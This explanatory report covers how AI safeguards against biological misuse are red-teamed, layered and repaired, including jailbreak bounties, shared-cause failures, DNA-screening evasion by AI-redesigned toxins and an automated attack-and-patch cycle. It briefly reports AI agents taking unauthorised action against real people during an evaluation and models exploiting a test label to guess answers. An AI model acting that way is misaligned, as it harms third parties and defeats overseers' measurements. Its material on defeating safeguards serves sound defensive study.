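Government testers have been more successful, at least up to late 2025. AISI had by then studied more than 30 advanced AI systems and reported a universal jailbreak for every one whose safeguards it had tested. AISI also says that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. These are the most worrying public results, and they come from an organisation with no product to sell. But AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and it often leaves the systems unnamed, so a hospital choosing between two models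 cannot use the findings to compare their safeguards.

OpenAI has also worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with Microsoft that covers safeguard testing, so more developers are opening their systems to this scrutiny.

### Bounties for biological jailbreaks

A bounty lets a company pay for results instead of hours, and OpenAI has run several for biology. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), announced in July, invited people with experience in red-teaming, security or biological and chemical risk to find a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten safety questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September with a similar ten-question challenge.

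OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* opened for applications in April 2026. It cut the set to five questions, and the prompt had to work from a new chat without setting off moderation. The first person to succeed would get $25,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme private and ongoing, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the main reward to $50,000.

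These rules make it easy to decide who has won, but they cover only one kind of attack. A bounty that nobody wins is weak evidence that the defences would stop someone who spreads the work over many conversations or accounts.

The public can't tell whether anyone won. Participants must keep their prompts, the model's answers and all their findings confidential, and neither 2026 announcement gives results. The higher reward may mean that OpenAI had trouble finding successful attacks for the old reward, or only that it wanted more applicants. OpenAI could publish the number of participants, their total hours and the number of full and partial successes without revealing how any attack worked.

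Bounties outside biology show why a company should define failure before testing starts. Soon after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic disputed a public claim that someone had jailbroken the model, according to SecurityWeek. Such disputes are hard to settle if one side counts any forbidden answer as a jailbreak and the other counts only reliable help with a serious attack. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers first write down what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they assume.

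### Why biology is harder to test

A security specialist who gets a model to write an attack program can test it by running it on an isolated computer, but nobody can responsibly test instructions for a dangerous pathogen by following them. Someone testing a biological model therefore has to rely on expert judgement, a prepared answer key or a harmless substitute, and any of these can be wrong.

Few people have all the expertise needed to test biological safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI explained that most expert red-teamers can't judge how harmful a biological answer is, while most biologists have little experience of exploiting weaknesses in models. Working alone, a red-teamer might report a confident but useless answer as a major breach, and a biologist might give up after a few refusals and conclude that the safeguards were sound. For its most sophisticated tests, OpenAI puts red-teamers and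 biologists in the same team.

Even specialists may be unable to tell whether a model's response would work in practice. SecureBio tested the helpful-only version of Astra on a task related to evading synthesis screening, and one response was the first SecureBio had seen to get full marks on both of the test's criteria. An automated grader would have recorded a complete success, but SecureBio's expert reviewers had doubts about the response's efficiency and reliability and could not establish whether it would work.

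Harmless stand-in tasks avoid some of this danger. OpenAI used unpublished results from an academic experiment on virus-like particles that can enter cells but cannot produce infectious offspring. Astra had to predict measurements the researchers had already made, so OpenAI could check the predictions without anyone doing new and riskier work. OpenAI acknowledges that both the experiment and the prediction task are less relevant to a real threat than the design problem they represent. Astra might do well on these particles but not on a dangerous virus, or do poorly because of some peculiarity of the particles.

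Stand-in tests can also fail because of flaws in how they are built or scored. OpenAI is retiring a test in which a model had to pick the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. Some early versions of its models had inferred from a label in the test software that only one answer was correct. The company is also retiring a DNA design test that scored designs using another model's predictions, because a high score might have come from copying that model's mistakes.

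Substitutes for hazardous questions have limited use in testing safeguards. If a substitute is harmless enough to share, a good classifier may let it through, and the tester learns nothing about how the classifier treats real hazardous questions. The developer can configure the classifier to restrict the substitute too, but this mainly tests whether it enforces a rule written for the test. At some point, a few trusted people have to test with the real questions.

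### Handling hazardous findings

A successful biological red-teamer may end up with a way past the safeguards and the answer it produced, both of which are dangerous. OpenAI asks the private firms to submit complete records of their attacks so that its staff can reproduce and fix the faults. Those records need at least as much protection as the model's restricted answers. It would be sensible to keep them on a separate system, let only a few people read them, and give everyone else only the score.

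The material used to test safeguards can itself be hazardous. OpenAI bases its more detailed testing on three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It doesn't publish these scenarios, but has shown them to selected outside experts for criticism. It also keeps its full report on Astra's safeguards internal because some of the details could help attackers. AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. In October 2026, it reported changes to the security of the systems it uses to test dangerous capabilities.

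Secrecy of this kind is justified, but it lets a company publish its good results and withhold the bad ones. Independent reviewers can reduce this problem if they see the evidence in private and are free to publish their overall judgement. AISI recommends that developers give their case for the safeguards to relevant third parties for criticism and publish a version with the sensitive parts removed. Readers could then learn how much testing was done and whether an outsider found it convincing, without learning how any attack worked.

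### When the testers find nothing

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that an outside bounty on Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The figure appears in its account of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so it is not evidence about biology, but it is a good example of how to interpret a test with no successes.

Suppose that testers of a given skill find a universal jailbreak once every *τ* hours on average, and that their chance of success is the same in every hour. The probability that they find none in *T* hours is:

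P(none) = e^(−T/τ)

For *T* = 1,000, this probability is 5% when *τ* is about 330. An unsuccessful test of 1,000 hours therefore gives good reason to think the average is above 330 hours, but no reason to think it is 10,000. Ten equally skilled people could work a combined 330 hours in less than a week.

Real testing is less regular than this. A leading specialist can do more in an hour than a beginner, and people learn as they go. Attackers can also use methods invented after the test. Testers, however, may have information that attackers lack, and they don't risk being banned or arrested. The test puts a bound on what a particular group could do with a particular amount of effort, and someone with more time or a better idea may do more.

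The red-teaming organisations Anthropic had engaged had found no universal jailbreak on long tasks, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first period of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such attacks, so it says it aims to make them take so much time and so many resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. That standard is more realistic than perfect resistance, but it depends on effective monitoring.

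The wording of a negative result also matters. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks, and its value depends on how the company defines "critical severity". In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described measuring resistance to new attacks as an active area of research, so any such definition is provisional. A useful report would give the number of testers, their expertise, hours and access, the definition of failure, and the date.

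The date of an assessment matters because a safeguard can get weaker without changing, as people discover and share new attacks. AISI recommends regular retesting for this reason. A standing bounty can also give early warning, since a sudden increase in successful claims would show that the company's last assessment was out of date.

### Testing complete agents

An agent might carry out steps that it would refuse to describe, so testers need to attack the whole system, including its tools, permissions and human approvals, and judge the result by the logged actions.

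Few public results exist from attacks on AI safeguards in biology. OpenAI's 2025 bounty covered ChatGPT agent, but it challenged participants to get questions answered, so it did not directly test what the agent might do with equipment. SecureBio's agent tests of Astra measured the model's ability, not its safeguards. In one test, the helpful-only version tried to rebuild biological AI models from published papers and reached 83% of their published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Managed access to a restricted model is less effective if an agent can rebuild that model.

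In a cybersecurity test, Anthropic let an automated attacker work for 400 turns and go back or start again whenever the model blocked it. SC Media reports that the attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly short and simple, and biology has its own classifiers, so these figures don't carry over to biology. The test design can still be used there, and it imitates a persistent attacker more closely than a list of single questions does.

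For biology, testers could give an agent an imitation laboratory with a simulated robot and a mock DNA supplier, then check whether the agent tries to order something restricted, whether the approval step stops it, and whether the log records what happened. The agent should have no route to a real supplier or a real robot. During a routine cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

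### Testing the versions for vetted users

Test results for the public version of a model don't apply to a less restricted version. Fable 5, the public version, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Each combination of model and safeguards therefore needs its own test. A single model can need many tests. For example, OpenAI can switch Astra to stricter refusals for accounts that look risky.

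A less restricted version should allow the approved work and still block the rest. OpenAI has published figures on both for its cybersecurity programme. Astra completed 92% of requests to show that a software flaw could be exploited when it had the programme's permissions for vetted defenders, and 2.4% without them. It fully completed 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, many of which the programme does not cover. OpenAI gives no comparable figures for the blocks that remain in its biology programme.

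Red-teamers should test those blocks from a vetted account, since an insider or someone with stolen credentials would have one. They should also attack the vetting, especially for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which relies on it most. OpenAI could authorise testers to apply on behalf of invented institutes, with plausible websites and research plans, and count how many applications its reviewers approve.

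## What is gained by combining layers

Every safeguard described so far lets some misuse through. Companies therefore use several together, so that someone who gets past one still has to get past the rest.

Safety engineers call the use of several layers of protection "defence in depth". The psychologist James Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for layers rather than the search for one extremely dependable technique, because no single technique guarantees enough safety.

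The Frontier Model Forum says that layers can cover different stages of an attack, and that they offer some protection if a developer has misjudged the risk. It recommends layers with "uncorrelated failure modes", meaning they don't tend to fail on the same attempts, and much of the benefit depends on this.

### Multiplying the failure rates

If *n* layers fail independently, and layer *i* misses a share *pᵢ* of attempts at misuse, the chance that an attempt gets past all of them is:

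P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In a hypothetical example, vetting lets through 20% of misuse attempts, a classifier misses 30%, and account monitoring misses 50%. If the layers fail independently, 3% of attempts get past all three (0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.03). Independence means, for example, that an attempt that has passed vetting is no more likely than any other to pass the classifier.

Now suppose that 10% of attempts defeat every layer for one shared reason, and the other 90% face the same odds as before:

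0.10 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.127

When failures with a shared cause are included, the share of attempts that get past all three layers rises from 3% to 12.7%, and those failures account for nearly four-fifths of the 12.7%. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. Those tests would show the layers missing 28%, 37% and 55% of attempts, and multiplying these figures gives 5.7%, less than half the true rate.

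The shared weakness also affects which improvement is worth making. A fourth layer that has the same weakness, but stops half of the attempts that don't exploit it, would lower the total only to about 11.4%. One that stops half of all attempts, including those that exploit the weakness, would lower it to about 6.4%.

Adding layers can block more honest users, because any one layer can stop a harmless request. If three layers each wrongly stop 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they stop about 3%.

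### Causes that several layers share

Layers built on the same model or training data are likely to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment from long before language models, in which Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also describes a newer study by Nogueira and colleagues, which found the same pattern in programs written by twelve AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

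A company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, build a classifier from a smaller version of that model, and use a third version to review flagged accounts. If all three misunderstand the same piece of biology, then in that area they give no more protection than one would. Design models have a similar problem if their developer uses the same list of hazardous sequences to clean the training data and to check the output, because a hazardous sequence missing from the list passes both steps.

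Separate companies can share a weakness too. Chan and colleagues attribute several known faults in synthesis screening to its reliance on similarity to known hazards instead of on what a sequence does. Two DNA makers with different owners and staff could therefore miss the same dangerous order.

If approval gives a user a more permissive model, a looser classifier and more patient reviewers, a thief who steals that user's credentials gets all three. One protection is to keep some limits that no approval can lift. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes such a limit in a screening tool for AI agents that design DNA. A user's access level affects how the tool treats many designs, but no level unlocks a design that the tool has refused.

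Layers can also fail together when the same people are responsible for them. If one team writes the safety policy, trains the classifier from it and instructs the reviewers, a hazard the team forgot will be missing from all three. This may be why even the most cautious models did badly on one subject in BioTIER, though nobody has published the reason. Chan and colleagues divide responsibility among eight kinds of organisation, including AI developers, cloud providers, DNA makers, laboratories and regulators. A single oversight is then less likely to affect every layer, provided each organisation does its own checks rather than assuming another has done them.

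An attacker may also search for a weakness that several safeguards share. A universal jailbreak can make a system drop all its safeguards at once, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. By the time the article appeared in 2025, Anthropic's bounty programme had found one, which the company fixed. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for such prompts in GPT-5.6. Account monitoring may still catch an attacker whose prompt defeats every check on a conversation, because it can also consider who is asking, from where and how often.

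### Measurements of layers working together

Researchers have seldom measured how much layers overlap. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap for systems that approve or block AI agents' actions, and found only one earlier study that had done so for a stack of AI defences.

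Yang tested a set of fixed rules and several language models on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which the system should have blocked. The table compares two pairs of layers.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

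Adding a second language model helped much less than multiplying the two models' error rates would suggest, and choosing one from a different company made little difference. Combining a model with fixed rules worked better, even though the rules were less accurate than either model, because their mistakes were largely unrelated to the models' mistakes.

A layer needs to be competent as well as different from the others. The rules missed 52.9% of actions from a field they did not cover. Yang then added rules for that field, which cut the rule layer's misses by about a fifth. But the language models had already caught nearly everything the new rules caught, so the rules added nothing to a stack with three of those models. A developer who improves the worst-scoring layer may therefore see no improvement in the stack as a whole.

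The results also depended on how Yang counted referrals for human review. One model referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if a referral counts as a success and 9.8% if it counts as a failure. This matters in biology because providers send difficult cases to specialists, and a referral doesn't stop anything if no specialist has time to review it.

Yang's experiment did not involve biology, vetting or account monitoring, and it did not include attacks adapted to the defences. An attacker who adapted could target the cases that all the layers miss, so the good result for the mixed pair does not guarantee protection against a determined person.

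The evidence from biology covers only parts of a layered system. Chan and colleagues cite a test called SPIKE-Bench, in which a language model's refusals poorly predicted how dangerous its protein sequences were. This suggests that refusals and sequence checks respond to different things, which is desirable when combining layers, but the test did not measure how often both fail. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined removing hazardous training data with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts harmful answers as the model forms them. The combination resisted some attacks better than data removal alone, but circuit breaking added at most a slight benefit against attempts to retrain the model.

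BioTIER tests a model's refusals and its provider's filter together, so its scores measure a joint failure rate. However, they cover only those two layers and single prompts, leaving out vetting and monitoring over time. *BioFirewall* comes closer to a full set of layers by combining screening, access levels and monitoring across a session in one tool. Its developers know of no earlier published tool that implements all the design-stage safeguards NTI has recommended. Its access levels still need an outside authority to verify users, so it cannot yet show how the whole combination would work with real applicants.

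Ordinary logs are of limited use for measuring how much the layers overlap, because a request that the first layer blocks never reaches the others. Testers would need to run every layer on every attempt, even after one has blocked it, and record each result.

### Letting one layer stand in for another

Providers also relax one layer when another is strong. In NTI's framework, a developer who hosts a model can check users less strictly than one who gives them the full model, because the host can monitor how they use it.

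Whether monitoring can make up for a looser access check depends on how many harmful users it catches. Suppose a strict check lets through 20% of people who intend harm and a looser one lets through 40%. The looser check with monitoring is as safe as the strict check alone only if monitoring catches at least half of the harmful users let through. If it catches a quarter of them, 30% still get through, and misuse is easier than under the strict check.

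The looser check also leaves the host with less information about its users. Carter and Butchello suggest that a flag from monitoring can lead to a follow-up with the user, but the host of a level 2 model may not know who the user is. This weakens the monitoring that is supposed to make up for the looser check. Asking unusually heavy users for identification restores some of the information but may miss someone who needs only a few designs.

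Trusted access programmes vet users more strictly so that they can block fewer of their requests in real time. By May 2025, Anthropic was letting some users work without the classifiers that restricted a model's answers. Its staff vetted these users by hand, looking at their organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with company policies.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a June 2026 case in which OpenAI did not use automated monitors to block the model's answers in real time, although it does for its main public models. OpenAI still trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. It also checks for misuse afterwards, using automated classifiers, signs from the account or organisation and, where available, specialist review. It can then ask the customer for information, or narrow or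 revoke their access.

Researchers get a model that does not interrupt legitimate work because of an alarming word. But if the model fails to refuse a harmful request, OpenAI can no longer withhold the answer, and later review can only prevent further harmful answers. Such review may be enough against a novice, who would need help with many steps, but it is less reassuring against an expert who lacks one piece of information.

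With the invented figures used earlier, impostors would get past vetting and monitoring in 10% of attempts (0.20 × 0.50) without the classifier, instead of 3% with it. To return to 3%, vetting would have to let through only 6% of impostors instead of 20%. OpenAI has added checks on the business itself for non-government applicants, but there is no published figure for how many impostors its vetting stops.

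The model's capabilities also affect the risk. OpenAI did not train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology or the creation of biological threats, and expected it to do worse on biological and chemical risk tests than GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computing power. But it matched or beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on all but one of these tests, so users get a highly capable model with fewer immediate checks.

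### Whether access control matters most

Vetting may seem to be the most important layer if it can replace so much else. Chan and colleagues call access control the most consequential layer, because a developer who releases the weights can no longer enforce the others.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, also favour controls on users, but for a different reason. They argue that filters suit biology poorly because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do, and a new threat may not resemble anything on a list. They propose three tiers of user checks, inspired by banks' rules against money laundering.

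The main difficulty for this view is the vetted insider, because vetting does nothing to stop someone who works at an approved laboratory. With the same invented figures, an insider gets past the classifier and the monitoring in 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%, of attempts, five times the rate for everyone else. If approved users also skip the classifier, only monitoring remains, and the rate rises to 50%.

Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get around monitoring as well as verification. OpenAI looks for use that does not fit the customer's approved purpose, but an insider whose approved project is similar to the dangerous work they intend may never visibly depart from that purpose. The customer's own controls on insiders are more important in such cases.

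Much of the disagreement comes from using "access control" for two decisions: whether to keep the model on the provider's computers, and whom to let use it. Chan and colleagues' argument is mainly about hosting, which they call "architectural rather than procedural". The possibility of misuse by an insider does not refute it, because a provider that hosts the model can at least record what an insider does and end their access.

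The objection applies much more strongly to relying on vetting. Vetting helps against outsiders, but everyone in a trusted access programme has already passed it, including anyone who intends harm. A provider that has removed most of the immediate blocks for these users should therefore put more effort into monitoring them.

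## Turning findings into repairs

When a company finds a flaw in one of its safeguards, it has to fix the flaw without creating another or blocking more legitimate users. Makers of ordinary software have a routine in which someone reports a flaw privately, the maker repairs it, and the details come out later. This routine is harder to follow in biology, because the report may be dangerous and few people can judge how serious the flaw is.

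### From report to release

Testers and account monitors mostly find harmful requests that got through. Users mostly complain about filters that block ordinary work, because those who wanted a dangerous answer and got it have no reason to report it. A company will keep tightening its filters if it listens only to its testers and keep loosening them if it listens only to its customers.

Whoever finds a fault should report it through a private channel, with enough detail for the company's staff to reproduce the fault. Staff then decide how urgent it is, which, like the testing, requires both a biologist and a security specialist. An attack that opens many restricted subjects to anyone with a free account should take priority over one that produces a single textbook fact. For the worst faults, the head of the safeguards team may need to order a stopgap the same day, such as sending every request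 on the subject to a weaker model, while engineers prepare a proper repair.

The right repair depends on the cause. Suppose a filter lets through detailed questions about growing a particular pathogen. If the filter's written rules never mention the subject, the people who write them should add it, and engineers should generate new training examples. If the rules cover it but the questions scored just below the threshold, lowering the threshold would catch them, but it would also catch harmless requests on many other subjects. If the model itself should have refused, it needs more training. If the questions came from a vetted customer with overly broad permissions, the staff who run the access programme can narrow those permissions without changing the filter. Different teams usually manage these parts, so someone senior to all of them has to choose which repair to make.

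Engineers then rerun the old tests alongside new ones, because repairing one behaviour can damage another. For example, when Reflection AI merged two versions of its Beam model, it lost about half of a gain in refusals. People who did not build the repair should write the new tests and include variations of the attack that the builders haven't seen. A separate set of harmless requests shows whether the repair also blocks legitimate work. Many of these requests should be closely related to the fault, such as vaccine researchers' questions about the same pathogen. Working biologists are the best judges of which blocked requests were routine.

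A manager who answers for both kinds of error should decide whether to release the repair, because a safety team working alone has little reason to count lost research and a sales team has little reason to count misuse. The company can first run the repair in the background and record what it would have blocked, as Anthropic did in its month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. After release, staff need to compare alerts and complaints with those from before, and be ready to reverse the change.

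### A weakness in DNA screening

A company that hosts its own model can repair it for every user at once. Synthesis screening is harder to repair because many companies make DNA and several others make the screening software. Wittmann and colleagues described one repair to synthesis screening in *Science* in October 2025.

Two years earlier, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used AI tools to design thousands of versions of the toxin ricin on a computer, and nobody made any of the proteins. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they then worked with the leaders of two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test whether screening software would recognise the designs, but the software missed nearly all of them.

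In computer security, a "zero-day" is a flaw that the defenders don't yet know about, and researchers often keep one secret until a repair is ready. A White House biosecurity official used the term for the screening flaw. Another official, the National Security Council's biosecurity lead at the time, advised Horvitz not to distribute the early paper, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). Horvitz and Wittmann set up a small response group modelled on the emergency teams that handle serious software flaws.

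Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, pressed the others on whom they could safely tell and admit to the group. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours could be included. Telling such a person adds little danger, and they may well be able to help with the repair.

In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. Software patched to detect redesigned ricin may still miss other redesigned proteins, so the group extended the test to 72 proteins, made up of 62 toxins, most of them under export controls or similar restrictions, and ten viral proteins. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* puts the total number of redesigned versions at roughly 76,000.

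Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one screening tool flagged only about 23% of these versions before the repair. After most of the software makers updated their tools, average detection was 72%. Science News, however, reports that the updated tools missed only about 3%. That figure probably covers only the versions most likely to work as toxins, since Ticong adds that the updated tools caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs.

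Concentrating on the versions most likely to work makes sense, since flagging thousands of useless proteins would only waste reviewers' time. But the study had to estimate which versions would work from computer predictions of their shape, so some of the 28% that the tools did not flag could be toxic, and many of those they flagged could be harmless. An average also hides differences between tools, which matter because each DNA order passes through only one maker's software.

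Nobody was in charge of the whole repair, as the table shows.

| Decision | Who made it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to test the software with redesigned toxins | Microsoft's researchers and leaders of the DNA makers | Late 2023 |
| How to change the software | The makers of each screening tool | Within about two weeks for ricin, then over several months |
| Which other proteins to test | Mainly James Diggans of Twist Bioscience and Beal | After the first patch |
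| When to tell the industry | The research group | About July 2024 |
| Whether to install the update | Each DNA maker | From about July 2024 |
| What to publish | The authors, with the reviewers and editors of *Science* | Up to October 2025 |
| Who may see the sensitive data | A committee of biosecurity experts | From October 2025 |

The group told the industry through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries. Members learned of the flaw and the repair together, with directions to the updated software, so there was no period in which the flaw was widely known but had no patch. However, this meant that for about ten months most DNA makers did not know their screening had a serious gap.

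A DNA maker can still ignore the update. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes most screening as voluntary and uneven, and Ticong notes that some sellers do not screen orders at all. Benchtop machines print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so an outside supplier may never see the full sequence. Chan and colleagues recommend building screening into these machines and updating it regularly. A machine that never received an update would keep the old flaw.

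It is hard to say how much danger the repair removed. Diggans, who also chairs the consortium, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins this way. Drew Endy of Stanford worries that attention to software flaws could distract from secret state weapons programmes, which may not need a commercial supplier. For both reasons, the jump in detection should not be treated as an equal drop in risk, though the repair still made sense because the first patch was quick and cheap.

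### Publishing the flaw

Publication took far longer than the repair. Wittmann recalls that the group wrote its paper within a month and expanded it within two months, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what it could responsibly release. Some of the experts it consulted wanted full disclosure so that others could build better defences, while others thought the possible consequences were too severe to share anything. *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work.

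The solution was to publish the paper and put the most sensitive material under the control of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. For each item, the authors asked how much it would help someone who could already assemble the same tools from public sources. They sorted the restricted material into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software flagged, and the code.

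Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. Applicants approved by the committee sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality, as Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them. OpenAI promises less to people it turns away from its biological models. The scheme also allows for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme.

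This arrangement made the published paper more useful than an earlier version from December 2024, which left out much of what the final paper contains. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says that even the early version persuaded biologists who had read other warnings about AI that contained little data. Researchers who want to build better screening can now apply for the test material. The group hopes that other teams can copy the arrangement and avoid most of the delay.

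### An automated repair cycle

People made all the decisions in the screening study. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, tried to automate much of the cycle for a language model. Their system has four modes, and they tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model.

Mode 1 removes risky text from training data by searching for keywords. Meng and Zhang tried three keyword lists of increasing strictness on CORD-19, a large collection of research papers about coronaviruses. The shortest list removed 0.46% of the records, the middle one 20.87% and the longest 70.40%. They did not test what a model trained on the remaining papers could do, so these figures measure how much text filtering removes but not how much it reduces risk. Most of what the longest list removed must have been ordinary science, which is a very large loss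 of useful training data.

Mode 2 trains the model to prefer safe answers. Each training example contains a request, a good answer and a bad one. The method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a copy of itself from before the training:

m = [log π(good) − log π(bad)] − [log π₀(good) − log π₀(bad)]

L = −log σ(βm)

Here π is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, π₀ is the same probability for the original copy, and σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity *m* measures how much more strongly the model favours the good answer than it did at the start. Training reduces the loss *L* by increasing *m*. With β at 0.1, the value Meng and Zhang used, *L* is about 0.69 when nothing has changed (*m* = 0) and falls to about 0.13 when *m* reaches 20.

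Mode 3 is a filter that checks requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. It can look for keywords, near matches, similar meanings, long DNA or protein sequences, and resemblance to known pathogens. In the standard tests, though, the check on requests relied on keywords and near matches. Meng and Zhang tested this check with the three keyword lists on 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests.

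| Keyword list | Harmful requests missed, of 30 | Harmless requests blocked, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 17 | 1 |
| Middle | 12 | 2 |
| Longest | 8 | 13 |

With the longest list, the filter caught four more harmful requests than with the middle list and blocked eleven more harmless ones. It still missed more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

In Mode 4, an automated attacker sends requests, then alters the ones that fail and tries again. When an attack succeeds, the system turns it into a new rule or threshold for the Mode 3 filter and a new training example for Mode 2. No person has to write these repairs, but Meng and Zhang chose the target, an attack success rate below 5%, and how many false positives to accept.

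In their larger set of attacks, the share that got a harmful answer through the whole system fell from 59.7% to 3.0% (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 5.0%). They credit most of the improvement to the training in Mode 2. In the automated red-teaming, average recall rose from 67.4% to 91.0% and the false positive rate fell from 26.8% to 2.7%. Reducing both kinds of error at once is much better than what any of the keyword lists achieved alone. A false positive rate of 2.7% would still be noticeable in a service for biologists.

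The tests before and after the repairs may not be directly comparable. The precision that Meng and Zhang report implies that about 55% of the prompts were harmful in the first test and only about 16% in the second. They also state in their abstract that the automated attacker achieved no successful jailbreaks under the tested protocol, but they give the 3.0% success rate in their results. The higher figure is safer to quote.

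The experiment also covered only one language model and one test procedure, and left out models that generate DNA or proteins and systems that control laboratory equipment. Meng and Zhang built both the attacks and the defence. They recommend that other researchers repeat the work with public sets of attacks, which would show whether the defence resists misuse in general or only the kinds of attack that Meng and Zhang built.

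### Repairs that fit only known attacks

Any repair built from examples carries the same danger. In machine learning, a system has "overfitted" if it does well on the examples it learned from but badly on new ones. Engineers can check for this by holding some examples back, as OpenAI did with one of Astra's automated attackers, but the result depends heavily on which examples they hold back. If they hold back a random tenth of the redesigned versions of ricin, the remaining nine-tenths will include close relatives of nearly every version held back, and the patch will look more effective than it is.

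A harder test holds back whole groups, such as every version of one toxin or every attack from one team of testers. Suppose a patch catches 99% of new versions of the ten toxins used to develop it, but only 70% of versions of ten other toxins. The lower figure better predicts how the patch will perform on a toxin nobody thought to include. This is why extending the work from ricin to 72 proteins justified several months of secrecy.

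Even when the examples are varied enough, a repair can leave the underlying weakness in place. Most screening still depends on similarity to known hazards, even after the updates. Chan and colleagues point out that this method can get worse without any attack, because a match becomes less informative as researchers add more relatives of dangerous pathogens to the reference databases. Horvitz wants screening to judge what a sequence does, regardless of what it resembles. That would be a more lasting repair, but it requires software that can predict the function of an unfamiliar protein. Wittmann expects the need for such predictions to grow as designed proteins become less like natural ones.

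### Filters that keep growing

Repairs to a filter can each seem sensible to the person who approves them, yet together block too many harmless requests. If 50 repairs each block a different extra 0.1% of harmless requests, together they block an extra 5%.

Meng and Zhang's answer is to fix an upper limit on false positives in advance and look for the best filter within it:

minimise JSR(λ) subject to FPR(λ) ≤ ε

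JSR is the share of harmful requests that get through, FPR is the false positive rate, λ stands for the filter's thresholds, and ε is the limit on FPR. With a limit of 10%, for example, the longest keyword list would be ruled out however many attacks it caught. Engineers who had reached the limit would have to remove an old rule, or write a more precise one, before adding another.

The right value of ε depends on how much harm the missed requests could do and how much research the blocked ones would have supported, so managers should choose it with advice from biologists, and it may differ between subjects. Staff should apply the limit to biological requests alone rather than to all traffic, and periodically test whether old rules still catch anything that newer ones miss. Anthropic's rewriting of the biology rules for Fable 5 shows that a company can narrow a filter as well as widen it.

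### Findings that few people can see

Secrecy hides a flaw from attackers, but also from people who could help. For example, a DNA maker outside the consortium may have heard about the screening flaw later than members did. Independent scientists also can't check a patch without access to the attacks it is meant to stop.

The screening study managed this by informing people in stages, starting with a few specialists, then the consortium and then vetted researchers. It helped that the people who found the flaw had the contacts to reach chief executives and White House officials. A graduate student who found a similar flaw might not know whom to call. Alexanian wants to set up a standing channel for AI developers to warn screening companies about a new capability before publishing it. The companies could then start repairs before the tool was public. This is especially valuable for a design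 model with open weights, because its developer cannot withdraw it later.

### Repairs that come too late

Automated attackers can produce new attacks continuously, but biologists must judge whether the answers are dangerous and whether a repair blocks legitimate work. If testers confirm ten faults a month and staff can repair eight, 24 faults will be waiting after a year. Ranking faults by severity ensures that staff repair the worst first. Grouping them by cause helps more, because one change to the rules may fix a dozen faults. A company that still falls behind should slow the release of new capabilities or restrict the affected subject until its staff catch up.

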